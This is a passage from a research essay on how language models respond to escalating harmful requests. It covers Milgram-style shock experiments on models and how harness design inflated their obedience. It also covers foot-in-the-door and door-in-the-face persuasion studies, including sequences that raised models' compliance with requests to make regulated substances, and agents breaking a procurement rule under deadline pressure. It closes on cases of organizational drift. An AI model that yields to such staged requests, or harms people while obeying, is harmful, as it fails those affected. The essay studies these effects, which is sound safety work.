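However, inserting presses also halves the number of chances to refuse. gpt-oss-20B finished 36 of 60 runs (60%) when it made all 12 decisions itself. If the risk of stopping were the same at every button, a model that made only six of those decisions would finish √0.6 of its runs, or about 77%. That would be 46 of 60 runs, and gpt-oss-20B finished 48, so having fewer decisions to make could explain nearly the whole increase for this model. Gemma 3n finished 54 runs where the same calculation predicts 42, so the precedents may have had some influence there. The calculation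 is crude, because a model is surely more likely to stop when Bob is begging than when he barely notices the shock.

The inserted presses also came without comments, so even in the "comments kept" conditions the transcript had only about half as much commentary. That reduction may matter more than the presses themselves. Inserting presses added 78 completed runs when the model's other comments stayed in the transcript, but only 40 when the transcript had no comments to begin with. For DeepSeek-V3, completed runs fell slightly without comments, from 34 to 32.

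A series with only the six even-numbered buttons would have been a useful comparison, because the model would have made as many decisions as in the runs with inserted presses, but without any false precedents.

### Comments removed from the transcript

Deleting the model's comments had a larger effect than inserting presses. The harness kept each PRESSED or REFUSE and removed whatever the model had written after it, much as an agent's harness might shorten a transcript to save space. DeepSeek-V3 pressed the last button in none of 60 runs when its comments were kept and in 34 of 60 when they were deleted. Gemma 3n's count rose from 29 to 59.

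Not every model showed this effect. In runs with no threat and no inserted presses, deletion raised the average highest button from 7.43 to 11.43 for DeepSeek-V3 and from 5.30 to 7.90 for Mistral Small. It made little difference for LFM2-24B, which was already near the maximum. GLM-4.5-Air's average fell slightly, from 4.07 to 3.53.

In the language model version, the researchers give the same model the same requests and control whether it can see its earlier objections. This lets them test whether objecting early helps a model refuse later, which recordings of Milgram's sessions could not show for people. For DeepSeek-V3 and Gemma 3n at least, seeing an earlier objection seems to make a later refusal more likely.

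The reason is less clear. The comments may give the model reasons to stop at the next button, such as Bob's pain or its own doubts about the procedure. Or, without the comments, the model may simply be continuing a column of identical words, which is closer to the explanation the researchers favour. One could test this by replacing every comment with a bland remark of the same length about the word list, which would break up the column without giving the model a reason to stop.

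Either way, the result is a reason to be wary of transcripts that record what an agent did but leave out its hesitation, as a summary in the emissions case might.

### Refusals that the software discarded

Some of the recorded obedience came from the harness, which discarded refusals in the wrong format and asked again. It discarded any reply that contained neither a recognizable refusal nor the word PRESSED, so it would have discarded "I'm sorry, but I can't continue with this." The harness ended the run and counted it as a refusal only after ten invalid replies in a row.

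Suppose a model refuses each request in the wrong format 60% of the time and presses the button 40% of the time. The chance of ten invalid replies in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, so the harness records a press at 99.4% of buttons. The model would reach the end of 12 buttons in about 93% of runs. If the harness had counted the same replies as refusals and applied the limit of five prods, the model would have reached the end in about 1% of runs.

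Something close to this example happened with OpenAI's two open-weight models. Depending on the condition, 33% to 62% of gpt-oss-120B's replies were invalid, as were 32% to 48% of gpt-oss-20B's. Pihlakas and Dagohoy think most of these were refusals but have not checked. If they are right, the table greatly overstates these two models' willingness to give the shocks.

The rule for classifying unusual replies was also biased towards counting them as obedience. If a reply did not open with one of the expected words, the harness searched it for "pressed" before "refuse". It would have recorded "Bob was hurt when I pressed the last button, so I refuse" as another press.

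LFM2-24B and Gemma 3n produced almost no invalid replies, so discarded refusals don't explain why they pressed the buttons. But an ordinary agent harness may also reject a malformed reply and try again. An agent that refuses in plain English when the software expects a tool call could therefore face the same request until it complies.

### The Haifa experiment

A University of Haifa experiment found a higher rate, with agents going to 450 volts in 79% of runs across 80 runs. In Calcalist's *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*, the brain researcher Ziv Ben-Zion describes giving Milgram's scenario to agents that included two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese open model Kimi. The researchers told each agent that it was the teacher in a memory experiment and that a real student sat in the next room, but not that the experiment was a simulation.

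Afterwards, the researchers asked the agents how moral their actions had been. The agents rated 450 volts as less moral than 300, and 300 as less moral than 15. Ben-Zion concludes that they understood they were doing wrong and did it anyway.

When a model refused because it was an AI system, the researchers told it to imagine that it was human. This probably raised the 79%, since it gave the model another chance to comply after a refusal. It also changed what the experiment tested, because a model imagining itself as a human participant has a well-known example to follow, in which most people go to the end.

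The moral ratings are weaker evidence than the headline suggests. Anyone can rate a strong shock as morally worse than a weak one without having considered the difference while pressing the switch, and a model could give the same ranking for shocks in a novel. A better test would be to ask the model before each choice whether pressing the switch would be wrong. The question itself might make the model refuse, which would also be a useful finding.

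The interview gives only a combined figure, but it seems to conflict with the earlier results for Kimi. If the researchers used only the four models named and ran each 20 times, Kimi must have gone to the end at least three times. Kimi-K2.5 never did in its 240 runs for Pihlakas and Dagohoy. The two teams may have used different versions of Kimi. Otherwise, the difference would have to come from the set-up, perhaps the instruction to imagine being human.

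### Deference without a series

Researchers have more often tested obedience with a single request. These tests measure how readily models accept a harmful order without build-up, but they can't show whether earlier steps affect compliance.

*Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, the largest of these studies, collected 10.1 million answers from 20 models. Each prompt describes a patient, makes an unsafe request and offers four options, two of them unsafe. For example, a hospital asks the model to save time by skipping the required steps after a critical brain scan. Each prompt also includes either no pressure or one of six kinds, such as a direct order from a senior doctor or the doctor's promise to take the blame.

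Overall, 11.7% of the answers were harmful. Orders and offers to take responsibility produced the most harm, but the increase was small. The counts that Omar, in *LLMs Can Do Medical Harm*, lists for the invented cases show harmful choices in 11.5% of answers after a direct order and 9.6% with no added pressure, when the prompt contained no safety reminder. Most of the harmful answers after an order would probably have occurred without it. (The neutral version still contains the unsafe request, so it isn't free of all pressure.)

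The models did much worse on cases based on real discharge notes. Without a reminder, 46.6% of their answers were harmful, and a short instruction to verify or escalate reduced this to 24.5%. So a model can give in nearly half the time even when it receives only one request. An experimenter who saw that rate at the end of a long series of requests might wrongly attribute it to the series.

In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) separated the effect of rank from that of a long conversation. They gave six models roles such as principal and teacher, and had one character make unsafe requests of the other. GPT-5 complied with 7.4% of requests from a superior and 5.2% of those from a subordinate. Qwen2.5 7B complied with 11.5% and 8.1%, respectively.

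Longer conversations did not make the models more compliant. Qwen's compliance with a superior was 11.5% at turn 5, 11.2% at turn 10 and 10.9% at turn 15, and compliance also fell slightly for Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5. The requests did not escalate step by step, and some were mild, such as one for a dirty joke. Still, the result makes it less likely that models comply at the twelfth button merely because an authority has been talking to them for a while.

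*CoBRA* (2025) turns Milgram's experiment into scenarios, scores each answer from 4 (most biased) to 0 (least biased), and averages the results over several wordings. The average is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't show how a model would act after complying 11 times. *ClinAuth* examines cases in which a model defers by staying silent and so permits a harmful medical decision, which a count of button presses would miss.

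### Recognition and role-play

The shock experiments are easy to recognize as versions of Milgram's. The Haifa researchers kept his voltages, and Pihlakas and Dagohoy kept the word pairs, the silent learner and, in half of the conditions, his last prod. Training data drawn from a large part of the internet contains many descriptions of Milgram's experiment, usually with its result.

Recognizing the Milgram experiment could make a model more or less likely to obey. The model might continue the story as it usually goes, or it might treat the experiment as a test of whether it can refuse. In Bose's conformity tests, naming the experiment made gpt-oss-120B far more likely to follow the group. The same model pressed the last button in 61 of 240 runs in Pihlakas and Dagohoy's experiment, but they do not report testing whether it or any other model recognized the experiment.

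A model could also take the whole scene as fiction. Pihlakas and Dagohoy say their subjects thought the shocks "were or could have been real", but give no evidence that they believed this. The model was playing a character called Alice and "pressed" a button by writing a word. In the Haifa study, the agents weren't told that the scenario was a simulation, but that doesn't mean they believed there was a student in the next room. It is also uncertain whether Milgram's participants believed the shocks were real.

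Role-play can't explain all of the results, though. Bob was fictional in every condition, yet DeepSeek-V3 gave him the final shock in 34 of 60 runs without its comments and in none with them. The model's earlier text affected what it did next, whether or not it treated the scene as fiction. Role-play is a much bigger problem for interpreting the overall rates and for using them to predict how agents with real tools would behave.

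A disguised version of Milgram's experiment would help with both problems. An agent could control a building's hot water through an ordinary software tool, with a manager who repeatedly asks it to raise the temperature by two degrees. Tenants would report first that the water was pleasant, then that it was uncomfortable, and finally that it had scalded a child. The requests would escalate as Milgram's did, but without a teacher, learner or shock machine, the model would be less likely to recognize the experiment. The tool calls would also show whether the agent raised the temperature or only described doing so.

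### Expressions of distress

Pihlakas and Dagohoy report that models complied while expressing distress, "just like human subjects did", but have not yet counted how often this happened. The comparison is tempting because the sweating and nervous laughter of Milgram's participants are some of the best evidence that they were torn between obeying and stopping.

Distressed words are much weaker evidence of conflict in a model than in a person. A model that has learned what reluctant people say while doing harm can write those words when they fit the scene. Mr. Lopez, a character in a report, was also described as sweating and shaking. The required format also put PRESSED before the comment, so unless the model had reasoned beforehand, the distress it expressed could not have influenced that press.

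A comment could influence the next press, however, and the deleted comments suggest that this sometimes happened. Any sentence giving a reason to stop might have had the same effect. Researchers could test this by removing the emotional language but keeping the reasons in some runs, and doing the opposite in others.

Pihlakas and Dagohoy cite Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), who found that a model's internal representations of emotion concepts affect what it does. Activating the one for "desperation" made cheating and blackmail more likely. Measuring such representations during the shock series could show whether they change as Bob's pain grows, even when the model's written comment stays cheerful, but it would not settle whether the model feels anything.

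### Asking for the last shock first

Pihlakas and Dagohoy suggest that models are vulnerable to gradual violations, but write that more experiments are needed to confirm this. Their table can't confirm it because the experimenter always began with the mildest act, so none of the runs started with button 12.

Such runs matter for models like LFM2-24B, which reached the last button in at least 26 of 30 runs in every condition, often with little prodding. It might press button 12 just as readily if that were the first request, in which case the 11 earlier requests would have had no effect. Kimi-K2.5 never reached the last button, so the gradual requests were not enough to get it there. An effect of gradual requests would be easiest to see in models between these extremes, such as Gemma 3n with its comments kept.

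The researchers propose a different test that hides the model's past actions, and they expect the model to comply less. That would be a good test of precedents. But the requests would still escalate one button at a time, and the model would still see Bob's reactions, so the test would not show how the model responds to the severe request without a build-up.

Three sets of runs would cover both questions. In the first, the model goes through all 12 buttons. In the second, the experimenter asks for button 12 straight away and explains that it is the strongest. In the third, the transcript shows another assistant pressing the first 11 buttons and Bob's full reactions, and the model takes over for the last.

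If the model presses button 12 equally often in all three sets, the series has no effect. If it presses it much less often only in the second set, the earlier steps matter, but it makes no difference who took them. A model that also presses it much less often in the third set, despite having read everything that happened to Bob, would be responding to having made the earlier presses itself. The counts should include every run that began, because a model that stopped at button 3 in the first set has refused the last shock too.

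## Small requests before large ones, in people and in models

Nobody has yet compared how language models respond to requests for gradually stronger shocks and to an immediate request for the strongest one. Psychologists have made similar comparisons in people since the 1960s, using milder requests, to measure the foot-in-the-door effect. Some participants get a small request and later a large one, while others get only the large one. Researchers have recently tried similar sequences on language models, and an earlier request made the models more compliant in one study and less compliant in another.

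### The soap survey and the garden sign

Freedman and Fraser (1966), in *Compliance without pressure*, reported two field experiments in Palo Alto, California. In the first, a caller from the "California Consumers' Group" phoned women picked at random from the telephone directory. One group answered a few questions about household soaps. A second group agreed to answer, but the caller said he was only lining up respondents and didn't ask the questions. A third group only heard about the organization. Three days later, a caller made a much larger request of these three groups and of a fourth that had received no first call. The caller asked the women to let five or six men spend two hours in the house, counting and classifying their household products.

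| First call | Agreed to the visit |
|---|---|
| Answered the questions | 52.8% |
| Agreed to answer, but got no questions | 33.3% |
| Heard about the organization | 27.8% |
| No first call | 22% |

The percentages fit groups of 36, so the gap between the first and second groups is only seven women. If that gap is real, doing a small favour has more effect than promising to do one.

In the second and more famous experiment, a researcher asked residents to display a three-inch sign or sign a petition, either for safe driving or for keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later, a different researcher, who did not know what each resident had been asked before, asked to put up a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign that would hide most of the front of the house for a week or more. Of the residents who had been asked to display the small safe-driving sign, 76% agreed. In the other three groups,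 47% agreed, compared with fewer than 20% of residents who had not been approached before. The 47% is more surprising, because signing a petition about California's beauty does not commit anyone to displaying a large sign about driving.

These rates include everyone who received the small request, as Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study* points out, though textbooks often describe them as the rates among people who had granted it. In the soap study, about a third of the women refused the first request and none of them later accepted the visit, so the rate among women who had answered the questions must have been about 79%. Comparing that with 22% would be a mistake, because women who will answer a stranger's survey are probably also more willing to let him in. Counting everyone keeps the groups comparable.

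### A smaller effect than the famous one

Later studies found a much weaker effect. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, pooled the early research and found a correlation of 0.17 between receiving the small request and granting the large one, even under the best conditions. If about half of all participants agree to the large request, a correlation of 0.17 means that roughly 58% agree with the small request first and 42% without it. The corresponding correlations are about 0.32 for the soap survey and at least 0.56 for the matching signs.

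Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2020), in *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, note that no later study has found effects as large as the original ones. They repeated the original procedure in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003, making a small request first increased compliance with the large one in Ukraine but not in Poland, and compliance fell over the following decade. People may now be less willing to let six unknown men into their homes, even after agreeing to a smaller request.

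The technique also works under narrower conditions than its reputation suggests. In the meta-analysis by Dillard and colleagues, it worked only for prosocial causes, and its effect depended on whether the first request came with an incentive. The delay between the two requests made no difference overall. But in *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) varied both the delay and the requester. A small request raised agreement to the large one unless the same person made both requests with no delay between them. In that case, people agreed less often than those who heard only the large request, perhaps because they felt they had already done their share.

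Milgram's experimenter worked in this way, which fits poorly with Gilbert's reading of the shock series as repeated use of the foot-in-the-door technique. A user who gives a chatbot one request after another does the same.

### Three accounts of the effect

In *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, Burger (1999) reviews six processes that a small request can trigger, including reactance, the urge to resist pressure. He argues that their combined effects explain when the technique succeeds. He may well be right, but an explanation with six causes, some of which increase compliance while others reduce it, is hard to disprove. Three of the six matter most for a comparison with machines.

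The psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory holds that people learn what they think partly by noticing what they do. A woman who has signed a petition concludes, without necessarily feeling any discomfort, that she is someone who supports good causes, and she acts accordingly when the next one comes along.

Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance requires discomfort. People feel an unpleasant tension when one of their actions clashes with another action or with a belief, and they try to remove it. Someone who has just helped a cause may feel this tension at the thought of refusing another request from it, and agreeing relieves the tension.

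People who want to appear consistent care about what others think of them. They don't want to look fickle to someone who has just heard them say yes, so they may agree to the second request even if they privately think it is absurd.

Since all three predict the basic effect, only changes to the experiment can separate them.

| Change to the experiment | Self-perception | Dissonance | Appearing consistent |
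|---|---|---|---|
| The person turns down several other requests in between | Weaker effect | Little change | Little change |
| A pill gives the person another explanation for feeling uneasy | Little change | Weaker effect | Little change |
| The second requester can't know about the first request | Little change | Little change | No effect |

The garden sign results suggest that concern for appearances is not the whole explanation, because a different person made the second request two weeks later. Dissonance is also an unlikely explanation, since few residents were probably against safe driving, and refusing a huge sign hardly conflicts with having signed a petition about scenery. Self-perception fits best. It also explains why an incentive matters, since people who got something in return can attribute their agreement to that.

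If people draw conclusions from what they do, as the theory holds, they should also draw conclusions from refusing. Snyder and Cunningham (1975) tested this further prediction in *To comply or not comply*. They asked some people to answer 8 questions by phone, which almost anyone would do, and others to answer 50, which almost everyone would refuse. They then asked both groups to answer 30. Compared with people who had received no earlier call, those who had started with the small request agreed more often, and those who had started with the large one agreed less often.

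Other findings fit self-perception less well. People should learn more about themselves from doing a bigger first favour, but Dillard and colleagues found no sign that the effort involved made a difference. Dolinski points out that people grant and refuse several requests on an ordinary day, so it is strange that a single petition should still shape their view of themselves weeks later. *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure* (Burger and Guadagno, 2003) reports the effect in students who already had a clear idea of who they were. Those students should have had the least to learn about themselves from signing a letter about homelessness, but they may care more about acting consistently with the view of themselves they already have.

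Refusal doesn't always lead to more refusal in people, either. In the door-in-the-face technique, a requester asks for something outrageous, is refused, and the same requester immediately asks for less. In the original experiment, this raised agreement to the smaller request from 16.7% to 50%. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (Feeley, 2025) reports an average correlation between the technique and compliance of 0.14 for what people say they will do and 0.08 for what they then do. The usual explanation is that the smaller request looks like a concession, which people feel they ought to return.

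### An easier request before an objectionable one

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested seven principles of persuasion on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on. The final request was always for help making a regulated substance. The researchers chose six substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and prompt version, 126,000 in all. Across all seven principles, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

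One of the principles was commitment, the researchers' name for a foot-in-the-door sequence. The user first asked the same question about a related substance that the models were more willing to discuss. The transcript showed a full answer, and the user then made the objectionable request. The models complied 83% of the time, compared with 47% when the user made that request alone. This effect is about twice the best average for people.

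Making the large request alone is a poor control for a claim about consistency, because it has no earlier turn. The treatment adds the assistant's agreement to a small request, but it also establishes a topic, gives the model a worked example to adapt, and makes the conversation longer. It may also make the user look more like a chemistry student. Any of these could raise compliance even if the model has no tendency to stay consistent with its earlier agreement.

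Small differences in wording also had a large effect. Compliance ranged from 19% to 57% across the seven control prompts, although they all led up to the same requests about the same six substances. That spread is as large as the increase in compliance from the earlier answer.

Another pair of prompts in the same study suggests that it matters whether the worked example appears as the assistant's answer. In these prompts, which tested reciprocity, the user supplied written instructions for an easier, related substance and then asked about the regulated one. One version described the instructions as handwritten and the other as a photograph. The model complied 31% and 24% of the time, respectively, compared with 47% for the lone request. If an example on the right topic were enough, these rates should have been far higher. The comparison is loose, since a user who supplies their own notes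 may seem more suspicious.

*Call Me A Jerk* (2025), an earlier and smaller study by the same team, found a similar effect. GPT-4o mini called the user a jerk in 19% of conversations when he asked directly, and in 100% after it had called him a bozo at his request. In another version, the user first asked whether the model could help with an unspecified task, and it answered "Of course!" It then used the insult only 13% of the time, so a general promise to help did not increase compliance. However, "jerk" is hardly a worse insult than "bozo", so the second request was more a repetition than an escalation.

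### A harmless question and a refused request

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, included the kind of control that the commitment test lacked. Nine models received 60 requests, each asking for a one-line opinion on which institution of a given class most deserved a particular criticism. Models often decline such questions for lack of evidence.

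Jordan made each request in several ways, ten times per model. In one version, the user made the request directly. In another, the user first asked a neutral factual question about the same kind of institution, which the model answered. In the door-in-the-face version, the user first demanded that the model rank every institution of that kind, declare the ranking objectively correct and call anyone who disagreed a fool or brainwashed. After the model declined, the user made the smaller request. A reply counted as compliant only if two judge models from other companies both classified it that way.

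| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After a refused larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
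| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |

Asking the harmless question first lowered compliance in all nine models, by about 18 percentage points on average. Agreeing to an earlier request is therefore not enough to make a model more likely to comply with a later one.

The refused request helped on four of the Claude models and hurt on Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the other two models, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Size and recency don't explain the split. The models' initial answer rates don't either, since Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro started at similar rates and moved in opposite directions.

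Part of the drop in compliance after a refusal may come from having any earlier turn in the transcript, rather than from the model staying consistent with its refusal, because the harmless question lowered compliance too. Gemini 3.1 Pro's compliance fell to nearly zero whether it had just refused a request or answered the harmless question. All nine models complied more often after the refused request than after the harmless question. Jordan rightly warns against using that comparison to judge the technique, because a user can always ask directly. It is the more relevant comparison for testing whether one refusal leads to another, though, because both groups have an earlier turn.

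Jordan also had models refuse a large request on an unrelated topic first. This lowered compliance significantly on five models and raised it on Opus 5 and Opus 4.5. For Haiku 4.5, the paper reports a drop of 30.5 points, which is impossible from a starting rate of 29.8%, so the figure may come from a separate set of direct requests. On every model, compliance was higher after a related refusal than after an unrelated one, by 0.7 to 22.8 points. Backing down from a larger version of the same request therefore seems to raise compliance at least a little on every model. The models differ mainly in how they react to having refused any request.

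Jordan's explanation is that a model continues the policy stated in its last turn, and that the wording of a refusal determines what the policy covers. A model that won't call a ranking objectively correct can still offer a hedged opinion without contradicting itself. If it has declined to write a harmful script, the same refusal covers a shorter script. This explanation fits the results on a second set of requests, which came from public tests of refusal and mostly asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. No model complied significantly more often after the retreat to a smaller request, and Opus 5 complied 13.3 points less often.

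The content of the request mattered far more than the sequence. Jordan took 265 requests that models had sometimes refused, all for usable material, and rewrote each to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the rewritten requests every time.

### Why the two studies disagree

Jordan's experiment included all three models that Meincke and colleagues tested (Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash), so the choice of models does not explain why the two studies' results differ. All three complied more after the easier chemistry question and less after the harmless factual one.

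A tendency to continue in the manner of the previous answer would raise compliance in the chemistry conversations and lower it in Jordan's. In the chemistry conversations, the easier request was of the same kind as the objectionable one, so the assistant's answer set a precedent for what the user wanted next. In Jordan's conversations, the harmless question led to a sober, factual reply, and naming the worst institution of its kind without any evidence would have been inconsistent with that reply.

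The final requests also differ, since one study asked for usable instructions and the other for an opinion. Jordan's own results show that sequences can affect the two in opposite ways. All 60 of Jordan's opinion questions came from a single template, so the 18-point drop may not hold for other kinds of request. If a harmless question also lowered compliance with the chemistry requests, the 36-point gain would understate how much the related answer contributed. Whether it does is unknown, because nobody has put a harmless chemistry question before the objectionable one.

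### An essay for or against Putin

Testing for dissonance requires a different kind of test, one in which the subject acts against an existing belief or attitude. In the standard human test, people write an essay against their own opinion. Their opinion then shifts towards the essay, and it shifts more if they believe they had a choice, because people who had to write it can blame the instruction.

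Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues tried this on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025). The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then gave its opinion of him. Its opinion moved toward the position it had argued, and moved much further when the prompt had offered what the researchers call an illusion of choice about which essay to write.

The effect of choice is the most human-looking part of the result, but dissonance isn't the only explanation for it. Self-perception theory also predicts it, because an essay written freely is better evidence of its writer's views than one written to order. The effect could also arise without any inner process. If the essay is still in the transcript, a model that has just praised Putin at length will tend to continue in that vein. Telling the model that the choice is its own makes the essay more like a statement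 of opinion than an exercise, and a matching rating is then the consistent way to continue. GPT-4o's training data also surely included descriptions of the classic experiment.

The pill in the table above would separate these explanations in people by giving them something else to blame for their unease. It has no obvious counterpart for a model, but one could still show a fresh copy of the model the same essay and say that a stranger freely chose to write it. If the copy's opinion of Putin shifted just as far, the essay's content would explain the shift.

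### Agents that had already resisted

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, studied resistance rather than agreement. Twelve models played a purchasing assistant in a company chat. Their instructions mentioned an environmental regulation under which the assistant should pick a certified supplier for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while an uncertified one with better quality and faster delivery charged $2,800. In this study, "compliance" means following the regulation, which often requires the assistant to disappoint the employee making the request.

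In some conversations, the employee sent a second message after the recommendation. When the assistant had picked a certified supplier and the employee asked it to double-check, it kept its choice 80 to 100% of the time. When it had picked an uncertified one, the same neutral question often led it to switch to a certified supplier. The exception was GLM 4.7 Flash, which tended to abandon its lawful choices and keep its unlawful ones.

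This asymmetry is hard to explain as commitment to an earlier choice, because an assistant that defended whatever it had done would have kept its unlawful choices as firmly as its lawful ones. The regulation in the instructions seems to have influenced most of these models more than their own last message did, at least once somebody asked them to reconsider.

Okamoto and colleagues also found that an assistant that had refused an employee's first attempt to get round the rule was more likely to withstand the next challenge than one that had followed the rule unchallenged. This resembles Modigliani and Rochat's finding that Milgram's participants who resisted early were more likely to refuse in the end. In both studies, though, those who resisted early may simply have been more inclined to resist from the start.

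Other work that Jordan cites shows how much this sorting could matter. In a study by Singhania and colleagues, attempts to extract harmful content succeeded 54.7% of the time overall, but only 6.6% of the time in conversations that opened with a refusal. Most of that gap could come from harder requests and more cautious models. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by inserting invented refusals into the transcript, and attacks still succeeded less often. So a refusal in the transcript, even one the model didn't write, can make the model more likely to refuse later requests.

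An agent can also break a rule without first making a series of small concessions. When the employee's first message mentioned an urgent deadline, and the regulation was loosely worded and weakly enforced, no model followed the regulation in more than 9% of conversations.

### Whether the earlier act has to be the model's own

For people, consistency means acting in line with something they did themselves. There is little evidence that a model's behavior depends on whether it produced the earlier step itself. Jordan describes the easier answer in the commitment test as scripted. If the researchers wrote that answer, the 83% result shows that models follow a yes that appears under the assistant's name, whether or not they produced it. Wei and colleagues' invented refusals worked in the same way. In Xiao and Yu's search task, describing earlier notes as another assistant's work made no detectable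 difference. The low rates in the reciprocity prompts are some evidence that the source does matter, since the related example there came from the user.

Most of these results fit the reading that a model infers a policy from the assistant's last turn and extends it to the next request, as long as that request falls under the policy. This would account for the chemistry questions, the sober factual replies and the refusals of usable material without assuming self-image, tension or an audience. It does not explain why Opus 5 became more willing after refusing something unrelated. Jordan suggests that the modest request may have looked reasonable by contrast.

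This reading was formed after the results were known, so it should make a prediction that could fail. The user in Jordan's experiment could begin by asking for a hedged opinion on something trivial, such as the worst kind of biscuit. This question is as harmless as the factual one, but the reply would be an opinion with little evidence behind it. If the reading is right, compliance with the next request should be higher than when that request is made directly. If compliance fell below that rate, as it did after the factual question, the reading would be wrong. If it rose, the researchers could repeat the test with the same opinion pasted in as a quotation from somebody else, to see whether compliance still rose.

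## How organizations slide into wrongdoing by small steps

In an organization, successive steps are often taken by different people. An engineer approves a launch by citing an earlier approval, and a new accountant closes the books the way her predecessor did. Conduct can therefore get worse even though no individual escalates, as it can among AI agents that work from one another's notes. The historical cases of such drift are vivid, but the experimental results are mixed. One series of experiments found that people were more likely to commit a severe breach when the chance came all at once than when it came gradually.

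### The O-rings before Challenger

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing the seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, where cold weather had stiffened the two rubber O-rings meant to seal it. For *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan went through NASA's records to find out why engineers had kept approving flights when they knew that O-rings were coming back damaged.

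The designers had assumed that hot gas would never reach the rings, but in 1981, after the shuttle's second flight, engineers found the first anomaly, a ring eroded to a depth of about a twentieth of an inch. They attributed the erosion to gas coming through small holes in the putty that shielded the ring, so they changed how they applied the putty. Tests also showed that a ring with a deeper cut would still seal.

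Those tests widened the definition of acceptable risk from no erosion to erosion up to a limit. When more rings came back damaged in 1984, reviewers compared the damage with that limit and with the earlier flight, and it looked normal.

Then, in January 1985, during an unusually cold launch, gas blew past a first ring and left soot behind it. Engineers attributed this to record low temperatures that were unlikely to return, and noted that the second ring had held. A few months later, a first ring failed to seal at all, and gas damaged the second one too. NASA responded with a formal launch constraint, then waived it for every later flight.

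A simple rule is enough to produce this history. Suppose reviewers accept any damage up to 5 units worse than their baseline. If the baseline stays at zero, they never accept more than 5. But if it rises to the worst damage they have already accepted, ten flights can bring them to 50, even though every review applied the same rule. The teacher in Milgram's experiment is in the same position if he compares each shock with the last one. At NASA, however, the process could have continued even if all the reviewers had been replaced halfway through.

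The evening before the last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F. Even this limit came from the drift, because 53°F was the ring temperature on the cold flight that had come back with soot. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it.

Vaughan argues that the NASA managers who approved the Challenger launch mostly followed the rules, though people often say they knowingly gambled with lives. The managers recorded each anomaly, tested it and took it through formal review, and nobody had to hide anything. If she is right, auditors looking for broken rules would have found little to report.

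The presidential commission that investigated the accident also pointed to a more ordinary failure. The engineers arguing on the final evening had looked only at flights with ring damage, which hid the link between cold and damage. Rings had shown damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer and on all four colder flights. A group could overlook such a link even if its standards had not slipped, although judging each flight against the previous one makes it easier to miss a trend across all of them.

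Vaughan's account also starts from a disaster and traces its causes backwards. Organizations often accept anomalies, usually after learning correctly that they are harmless, but few people write about those cases. After the shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, investigators found that NASA had come to accept foam striking the shuttle in much the same way as Vaughan describes. Two accidents at one agency are good evidence that the process exists, but they can't show how often it ends badly.

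### How a fraud becomes routine

The shuttle engineers believed they were doing their jobs properly. *The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations* (Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand, 2003) gives a three-part explanation of how people come to take part in conduct that they would call corrupt if they read about it elsewhere.

Institutionalization turns an act that once required a decision into a routine that people repeat without deciding again. Rationalization gives them reasons to believe the act isn't really wrong (nobody was hurt, the company needed it, others do worse). Socialization draws in newcomers, whom a group may reward for fitting in, introduce to gradually worse acts, or lead into corruption through a compromise that solves an immediate problem. Each process supports the others. A newcomer who finds that pleasant colleagues already do the act routinely and have a respectable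 name for it has little reason to think of it as a crime.

The accounting fraud at HealthSouth, an American chain of rehabilitation hospitals, fits this description well. According to a 2003 complaint by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, senior accounting staff met whenever earnings fell short of Wall Street's expectations and made up the difference with false entries. By 1997 they were calling these "family meetings" and themselves family members. They kept many of the entries below the size that auditors would question. Five successive chief financial officers later pleaded guilty to charges connected with the fraud.

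The regular meetings are a clear case of institutionalization, and the word "family" made taking part a form of loyalty. The five finance chiefs look like examples of socialization, but a company can also promote people who have already shown that they will go along, in which case the job didn't have to change them.

The size of the first steps is also hard to establish. Aaron Beam, the first of the five, has described years of aggressive accounting before the outright false entries began. Engelmann and Fehr (2016), in *The slippery slope of dishonesty*, quote a similar remark by Bernard Madoff, who ran an enormous investment fraud. His secretary remembered him saying that you start by taking a few hundred or a few thousand, get comfortable, and before you know it, it has snowballed. Both men had good reason to remember a gentle start, because sliding into crime sounds less guilty than choosing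 it.

### Watching someone else's conduct slip

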